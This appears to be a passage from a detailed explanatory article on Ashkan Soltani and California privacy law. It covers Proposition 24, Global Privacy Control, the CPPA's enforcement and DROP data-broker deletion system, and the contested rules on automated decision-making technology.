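Proposition 24 divided privacy groups. The ACLU opposed it, as did a coalition of advertisers, while Consumer Watchdog and Common Sense Media supported it. EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation took no position. The critics had three main complaints, and Soltani answered each of them in the interview:

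- **Companies could use people's data until they opted out, instead of having to ask first.** Soltani said Mactaggart had originally wanted an opt-in law, but had changed his mind after experts raised First Amendment concerns. A browser setting could make opting out easy.
- **Businesses could charge people for privacy.** Soltani replied that if sites had to serve people whose data they couldn't sell, only publishers with rich backers would survive. He hoped for other ways to fund the news, but thought they weren't ready.
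- **People still could not sue over most violations.** Soltani called such a right "essentially nuclear" for companies and did not expect any state or federal law to include it.

The last reply was a political forecast and did not address whether people should be able to sue. It was also too sweeping, because Illinois had let people sue over the misuse of fingerprints and face scans since 2008. The reply about publishers was stronger, but a capped fee still makes people with less money more likely to accept tracking. Soltani's answer on opting out depended on whether the browser setting would work.

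### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

An earlier browser setting, Do Not Track, adds a short line, `DNT: 1`, to every request for a page, image or script, so the message reaches the site and all the trackers on the page. No American law required companies to act on the signal, and most ignored it. The web's main standards body closed its Do Not Track working group in 2019.

Global Privacy Control, which its developers announced in October 2020, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to its requests, and scripts on the page can also read the setting. But users who turn it on are telling companies only not to sell or share their data, rather than not to track them, so a site may still record what visitors do on its own pages. The state could make this narrower request binding because it matches a right that Californians have under the CCPA.

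Under California's rules, a business that sells or shares data must treat the signal as a valid opt-out for that browser or device and for any profile linked to it, even a profile without a name. If the business knows who the visitor is, for example from a login, the opt-out applies to that person too. The browser sends the signal with every request, so clearing cookies doesn't erase the opt-out. The Berkeley team had found in 2009 that clearing cookies did erase the advertising industry's opt-out, which was itself a cookie.

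The attorney general was the first to enforce the requirement. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million, partly over allegations that it had ignored these signals, as described in Ropes & Gray's *California Court of Appeal Restores CPPA Authority to Enforce Privacy Regulations* (2024). By then some law firms were arguing that Proposition 24 had made honoring them optional. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, who had worked on the proposition with Soltani, called this "a bad faith interpretation of the law" in IAPP's *FTC alum Soltani selected to lead CPPA*. The agency's first rules, in 2023, made clear that businesses had to honor the signals.

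Soltani led the Global Privacy Control project with Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University, and told Angwin that he had helped organize the group behind it. His role in Do Not Track is less clear. Hunton's *California Privacy Protection Agency Appoints First Executive Director* calls him one of its architects and dates it to 2009, but Chris Soghoian and Sid Stamm built the Firefox add-on that first sent the signal in July of that year. Soltani did discuss Do Not Track proposals with the Senate in 2011 and argue for the idea in *Behavioral Advertising*.

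Global Privacy Control helps only people whose browser supports it and who have turned it on. The Opt Me Out Act, a California law signed in October 2025, will require browser makers to include such a setting from January 2027. Sites also have to obey the signal, and in 2025 the agency joined other states in looking for businesses that didn't, according to Hudson Cook's *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a New Era of Privacy Enforcement*.

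### Building the agency

The governor, the attorney general and the legislature choose the five members of the CPPA's board. The board adopts the agency's rules, decides enforcement cases after the staff have investigated them, and appoints an executive director to run the staff. Jennifer Urban, a Berkeley law professor, has chaired the board since before Soltani's appointment. Mactaggart later joined the board, and in November 2024 he cast the only vote against moving its draft rules on automated decisions to formal rulemaking. Ozer, who had condemned the CCPA in 2018, became a member in December 2025.

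The board appointed Soltani on October 4, 2021, and he was the agency's first employee. Proposition 24 required final rules by July 1, 2022, less than nine months later. "You're building the airplane as you're flying," John Davisson of EPIC said in Bloomberg Law's *Soltani Brings Technical, Regulatory Expertise to Privacy Agency* (2021). Brookman expected Soltani to be aggressive, especially towards advertising technology. The law professor Eric Goldman hoped the agency would weigh privacy against other interests, and warned that always putting privacy first would serve California badly.

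The agency published its proposed rules on July 8, 2022, a week after the final rules were due, and they became final on March 29, 2023, almost nine months late. Soltani wrote in *Note from the Executive Director* (2024) that the agency had fewer than a dozen employees when it completed them. The rules explained how businesses had to carry out the new rights, and Soltani emphasized in Marketplace's *California's data protection law expands to cover employees* (2023) that opting out had to be as easy as opting in. The rules covered 12 of the 15 areas that Proposition 24 had listed, and the agency left the other three (cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions) for later.

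The California Chamber of Commerce sued the day after the rules became final. Proposition 24 had set July 2022 as the deadline for the rules and July 2023 as the start of the agency's enforcement, and the Chamber argued that voters had therefore intended to give businesses a year to prepare. It wanted no enforcement until a year after the agency finished the rules in all 15 areas. On June 30, 2023, the day before enforcement was to begin, a trial court accepted part of this argument and delayed enforcement of each rule until a year after it became final. The order barred the agency from enforcing its new rules until March 29, 2024, although the older regulations remained in force.

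The agency and the attorney general asked a higher court to overturn the delay. According to the CPPA, its general counsel, Philip Laird, said the delay hurt consumers and the businesses that had already done the work to comply. On February 9, 2024, the California Court of Appeal reversed the trial court in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. The Superior Court of Sacramento County*. The judges agreed that the agency had missed its deadline, but found no "explicit and forceful language" in the law requiring a year's wait, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *California Appeals Court Vacates Enforcement Delay of CPPA Regulations*. The ruling let the agency enforce the 2023 rules only seven weeks sooner, but it mattered more for later rules, which would no longer face an automatic one-year delay.

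The enforcement staff had started work by then. On July 31, 2023, the agency announced an inquiry into connected cars, which can collect data through their apps, sensors and cameras. Soltani called them "connected computers on wheels" and said they could monitor people inside and near them, Legal Dive reported. California had more than 35 million registered vehicles.

The agency issued its first enforcement advisory, which did not have the force of law, on April 2, 2024. Its staff had noticed that some businesses demanded unnecessary personal information from people trying to use their privacy rights. In the advisory, the agency reminded businesses to ask only for what they needed to handle the request, according to Hunton's *CPPA Issues First Enforcement Advisory*.

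Soltani said that spring, in AdExchanger's *7 Things You Should Know About California's Privacy Watchdog*, "Now, the kid gloves are off." But the agency announced no CCPA settlements while he was in charge. When he announced his departure in November 2024, it had about 45 employees in seven divisions and dozens of open investigations. It was the first US state agency with full voting rights in the Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of privacy regulators. Soltani wrote that the agency was no longer a "startup" and that this was the right time to leave. He left in January 2025.

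### The first penalties

Tom Kemp, an entrepreneur and author who had advised on Proposition 24, took over on April 1, 2025. The agency's first two public CCPA settlements, announced that spring, both concerned violations from 2023, according to IAPP. Honda, the first carmaker penalized as a result of the connected-car inquiry, paid $632,500. Among other things, it had demanded too much information from people who wanted to opt out, the practice the 2024 advisory had warned about. The case had little to do with data from the cars themselves. The clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid about $345,000.

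The penalties have since grown. In November 2026 FedEx agreed to pay almost $3 million. In *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*, Smalley (2026) identified this as the largest fine in the agency's history.

### The Delete Act

The agency began work on its best-known service under Soltani and opened it under Kemp. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. Californians could already ask each broker to delete their data, but few knew which companies to ask. Nearly 150 of about 570 registered brokers reported receiving no deletion requests from Californians in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

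The Delete Act, which State Senator Josh Becker wrote and the governor signed in October 2023, was designed to fix this. It required brokers to register with the agency every year and the agency to build a system that would let people send one deletion request to all of them. Under Soltani, the staff set up the registry in less than two months, and about 500 brokers had registered by April 2024. The staff also began work on the deletion system, but the agency completed it and its rules in 2025, after Soltani had left. Kemp had advised on the bill.

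The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, opened in January 2026. It works as follows:

1. A Californian confirms that they live in the state and enters details such as names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers.
2. DROP turns each detail into a hash, a scrambled code that brokers can compare with their own records without seeing the original.
3. Since August 1, 2026, every broker has had to download the list of hashes at least once every 45 days and look for matches.
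4. If a broker finds a match, it must delete the person's data and any more that it acquires later.
5. The broker reports whether it deleted the record, only stopped selling it, found it exempt or found no match.

A broker that ignores these requests can be fined $200 for each one. Kemp told IAPP that this adds up quickly, and a million ignored requests would bring $200 million in fines. By mid-2025, the agency had imposed only five-figure penalties under the Delete Act, for failing to register.

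About 18,000 people submitted requests in the first 48 hours, and 242,000 had done so by February 27, 2026, according to White's *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. The agency, which now calls itself CalPrivacy, gave its latest figures on November 24, when it announced that Kemp would leave in December. More than 600,000 people were using DROP, with an average of over 200 deletions each. That is about 1.5 percent of Californians and more than 120 million deletions in total.

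The agency counts users through its own system but relies on brokers to report deletions. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on the privacy company Sirveil's blog, pointed out that a broker can correctly report a deletion and still have exempt data, data the person gave it directly, and backup copies. One deletion could also mean a single detail or a full profile. Independent auditors will have to check brokers every three years from January 2028, and the agency began formal rulemaking for those audits in November 2026.

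## The rules on automated decisions and Soltani's view of AI, 2021–2026

When the agency finished its first regulations in 2023, it left the rules on automated decisions for later. Their legal basis is a single clause of Proposition 24, reproduced in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023). The clause directs the agency to write rules that let people opt out of automated decision-making technology, including profiling, and get information about how businesses use it. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their health, interests or performance at work. A business that receives an access request must also give the person meaningful information about the logic of the process and describe its likely outcome for them.

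The clause does not specify how much a human can take part in a decision before it stops being automated, and most of the later dispute was about that.

### "No AI without PI"

At a privacy conference in Washington on April 3, 2024, Soltani explained how he read this mandate. "We touch the AI that I think concerns harmful uses of personal information," he said (IAPP, 2024). According to Inside Privacy, he added that the agency did not "touch on all of AI", but that "there is no AI without PI", meaning personal information. IAPP's fuller quotation shows that he meant this as a joke, and continues, "We don't touch the IP [intellectual property], but we will address the PI."

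The joke describes the agency's position well enough, though it isn't literally true, since a model that forecasts the weather doesn't need anyone's personal data. A privacy regulator has no general authority over AI, but it can regulate many AI systems because companies train them on data about people or use them to judge people. Neither account of the talk mentions Soltani discussing dangers of AI that don't involve personal data.

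In his other main statement, released with the first draft in November 2023, Soltani said that automated decisions and AI could "transform key aspects of our lives" and that he was proud California was giving people more control over them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023) credits the drafting to the board's New Rules Subcommittee, whose members included Vinhcent Le. Soltani thanked both the subcommittee and the staff. He ran the staff who worked on the text, but the board made the decisions about it, and he had no vote there.

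### The first draft

The November 2023 draft's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) included any system that processed personal information and used computation to make a decision, carry one out or "facilitate human decisionmaking". A program that only advised a human could therefore count.

The duties applied only to three uses: making decisions with serious consequences, such as those about jobs, pay, loans, housing, insurance, education, healthcare or essential goods; profiling workers, job applicants and students, for instance with keystroke loggers; and profiling people in public places such as shops and hospitals. The subcommittee also gave the board the option of adding profiling for behavioral advertising, profiling children under 16, and using personal information to train automated decision-making technology.

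Take an employer that uses software to score and rank job applicants. Under the first draft, the employer would have had to do the following:

1. Before running the software, it would tell applicants why it was using it and how they could opt out. "To improve our services" would be too vague. A link would lead to an explanation of the software's logic, the factors that most affected the score, the role of any human, and whether anyone had tested the software for validity, reliability and fairness.
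2. If an applicant opted out beforehand, it could not run the software on that person's data. If the applicant opted out later, it would have to stop within 15 business days and neither use nor keep the information it had already processed.
3. If it rejected an applicant, it would have to tell them that they could ask for an explanation and complain to the agency or the attorney general.
4. If the applicant asked, it would have to give their score, explain how the software had reached it and how the employer had used it, and show the range of scores that people could receive.

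The opt-out had exceptions for security, fraud and physical safety. Another covered services that a person had requested, if the business had no reasonable alternative to the software. The draft's example was a job-matching service that had to screen thousands of résumés in a few hours for a job starting the same day, which humans could not do. A business could also refuse an opt-out if the alternative would be less fair, for example because it was more likely to disadvantage a protected group.

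The draft still relied on notice and choice, the approach whose weaknesses Soltani had documented at Berkeley, but it gave the choice legal force. A cookie banner would not be enough as a way to opt out, because cookies concern the collection of data and not necessarily its use in decisions.

### The March 2024 revision

The staff brought a revised text to the board on March 8, 2024. AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), an archived copy, shows that "facilitate" had become "substantially facilitate", which meant that software now had to be a "key factor" in a human's decision, as when a reviewer relied mainly on a score. The text exempted calculators, spellcheckers and spreadsheets unless a business used them to make such decisions. An employer that used spreadsheet formulas to choose whom to fire would be using ADMT.

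The revision was narrower in that respect, but it turned two of the optional additions, on advertising and on training, into proposed text. In a split vote, the board moved the draft towards formal rulemaking.

At the April conference, Soltani expected the formal process to start in July and take up to a year. He wanted to hold public meetings around the state first, "probably not just with lobbyists in Sacramento". The process started in November instead. California requires an economic assessment of major regulations, and the agency's economists spent about eight months on this one. The state's finance department did not receive it until August.

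### The November 2024 vote

On November 8, 2024, at the meeting where Soltani's departure became public, the board voted 4–1 to begin formal rulemaking. Soltani attended remotely. Mactaggart cast the dissenting vote, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024) records his objections at length.

Mactaggart's basic complaint was that the draft covered ordinary software that posed little threat to privacy. The draft applied to decisions that gave people "access to" essential goods and services, as well as decisions that denied them. He thought customers could therefore ask Amazon to deliver a package, or a hotel to book a room, without using automated software. The companies would refuse, but would first have to build a system for receiving and rejecting such requests. He said an opt-out from advertising based on a company's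 own customer data would "break the internet". According to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Advances Regulations, Might Loosen Rules on Automated Decisions*, he also objected that spreadsheets were exempt while regression analysis, another old technique, was not.

He also said the clause was "literally lifted" from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. He argued that the agency was trying to use ten lines of a 60-page measure to "backwards regulate AI", and he thought regulating AI was the legislature's job. He proposed limiting the rules to cases where someone had been refused something essential, such as a loan, and dropping the opt-out whenever a human was materially involved. Failing that, he wanted to remove the articles on risk assessments and automated decisions from the package.

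Jennifer Urban, the chair, answered that "solely" was unclear even in Europe, and that a company should not escape the rules by pretending that a person had made the decision. As she understood it, the word had been left out of California's law deliberately. She called Mactaggart's ideas useful and said the formal process was the best place to work on them. Philip Laird, the agency's lawyer, said exceptions in the draft already covered some of the examples he had heard that day, though he didn't say which. He said rewriting the draft first would take another six to nine months.

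Although Le had helped draft the rules, he agreed with some of the criticism. He did not want risk assessments for a Booking.com reservation, and he hoped revisions would bring the estimated cost of the package below $3.5 billion. He wanted the rules to focus on cases such as a job applicant rejected by hiring software who might be able to show that a qualification made up for missing experience. Mactaggart replied that a credit card company had recently turned him down by form letter and that he, too, had wanted to know why. He and Le largely agreed on which decisions mattered, but Mactaggart had been hearing for a year that the board would narrow the rules later, and he no longer believed it.

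The delay bothered other members too. Jeffrey Worthe asked why he should be comforted if nothing had changed from a business perspective, but voted to go ahead. Drew Liebert urged the board to let the public comment first.

### Had the agency exceeded its powers?

Business groups made the legal case in more detail. *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a submission from CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, argued that Proposition 24 had not created a separate right to opt out of automated decisions. The agency could therefore only explain how existing rights, such as the right to forbid the sale of data, applied when a company used ADMT. The chamber pointed out that Proposition 24 never mentioned artificial intelligence. It argued that a decision a human can overturn is by definition not automated, and that software which only supports a decision does not make one. The chamber also accused the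 agency's unelected board of enacting policies that had recently failed in the legislature, including AB 2930, a 2024 bill on automated decisions.

Consumer Reports replied in comments on a later draft that the rules were well within the agency's authority (Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman, 2025, *Comments of Consumer Reports*). It relied on the clause's call for opt-out rights for ADMT "including profiling" and on the statute's definition of profiling, which includes any automated processing that evaluates a person's preferences, interests or behavior.

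The chamber's claim that there is no separate opt-out is hard to reconcile with the clause. People could already forbid the sale of their data whether or not software was making decisions about them, so if the chamber were right, the words about opting out of ADMT would add very little. Its point about the word "automated" is stronger, though the wording can support either view. If Mactaggart is right that the clause came from Article 22, that suggests the drafters meant fully automated decisions, but the omission of "solely" suggests they wanted something wider.

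Gedye and colleagues objected on practical grounds to exempting decisions that a human reviews, because people tend to defer to automated systems, even when they suspect a fault, and companies have reasons to hurry reviewers. They cited a ProPublica investigation of the insurer Cigna, whose doctors could reject claims without opening the patient's file and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They also cited faulty hiring software. Journalists had found that one product's assessment of an applicant changed when the person put on glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. Another gave high marks for English to someone who had answered entirely in German.

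### The final text

The rules were narrowed, as Mactaggart wanted, in the spring of 2025, after Soltani had left. The board unanimously approved the final text on July 24, 2025, according to *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025). The state's Office of Administrative Law approved it in September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the ADMT rules.

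ADMT now means technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace" it, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). The National Law Review explained that "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyze it, and must have the authority to change the decision.

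The list of significant decisions is also shorter. According to the law firm Coblentz, it covers finance, employment, housing, education and healthcare. The first draft also included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods. Without essential goods, Mactaggart's example of package deliveries mostly no longer applies.

For the employer that ranks job applicants, the two versions compare as follows:

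| | November 2023 draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software ranks applicants and a recruiter decides | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter's review is real |
| Software rejects applicants by itself | Covered | Covered |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes, including how the employer will assess people who opt out |
| Right to opt out | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, but not if applicants can appeal to a human, and with other exceptions |
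| Explanation on request | Yes | Yes, but the employer may withhold trade secrets |
| Reminder of that right after a rejection | Yes | No |

The change in the first row matters most. Gedye and colleagues noted that many employers use such software to pick promising candidates from thousands of résumés and then let a manager choose. Under the final rule, applicants to those employers may never learn that software ranked them. Losing the reminder also hurts everyone else, because people are most likely to want an explanation just after a rejection.

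The employer must also carry out a written risk assessment before using ADMT for significant decisions, setting out the purpose, the data involved, the risks to applicants, the safeguards and the expected benefits. Earlier drafts of the rules would have forbidden the processing if the risks outweighed the benefits, but the May 2025 draft weakened that provision. It also cut a requirement to check that profiling based on people's faces, voices or bodies worked as intended and did not discriminate unlawfully.

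### Advertising and training data

The agency had proposed to let people opt out of behavioral advertising even when a company used only data from its own sites and apps. The existing opt-out covered only ads based on people's activity across different businesses. At the November meeting, Lou Mastria of the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, compared the draft to asking a shopkeeper not to recommend anything.

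The May 2025 draft dropped the proposal, and the final rules do not mention behavioral advertising. Gedye and colleagues wanted the proposal restored. They agreed that a universal browser signal would be a poor fit, because someone might want personal recommendations from one company and not another. They thought each company should instead offer its own way to turn them off.

In April 2024 Soltani said the draft included a right to opt out of having personal data used to train AI models. The March text also required companies to complete a risk assessment before using personal information to train systems that could be used for certain purposes, including making significant decisions, identifying people, producing deepfakes and running generative models. CalChamber objected that training does not result in a decision about any particular person. That is true, but a privacy law can regulate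 how companies use personal data before any decision is made.

The final ADMT rules apply only to significant decisions, so they no longer include the opt-out for training. Joglekar and colleagues say companies must still assess the risks before they train systems for such decisions.

The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. In its official replies, the agency said it had removed the references to simplify implementation, and that the rules could still apply to personal information processed by AI "whether stated expressly or not". That is close to what Soltani had said in April 2024, though the final rules give people far less control over this use of their information than the draft he was describing.

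### Soltani's work since 2025

Soltani now works as a consultant and expert on state and federal privacy matters, according to EPIC, which doesn't name his clients. In its biography of him, EPIC says the agency "completed critical rulemaking" under his leadership. That is true of the 2023 regulations, but the board adopted the rules on automated decisions six months after he left. He commented on drafts of those rules, and his comments don't show whether he would have accepted the final compromise.

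They also do not address whether Congress should override state privacy laws, which has since become a concern for the agency. In Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Leader's Goal* (2026), Michael Macko, who already ran the agency's enforcement division under Soltani, warned that a privacy proposal from House Republicans could hinder the agency.
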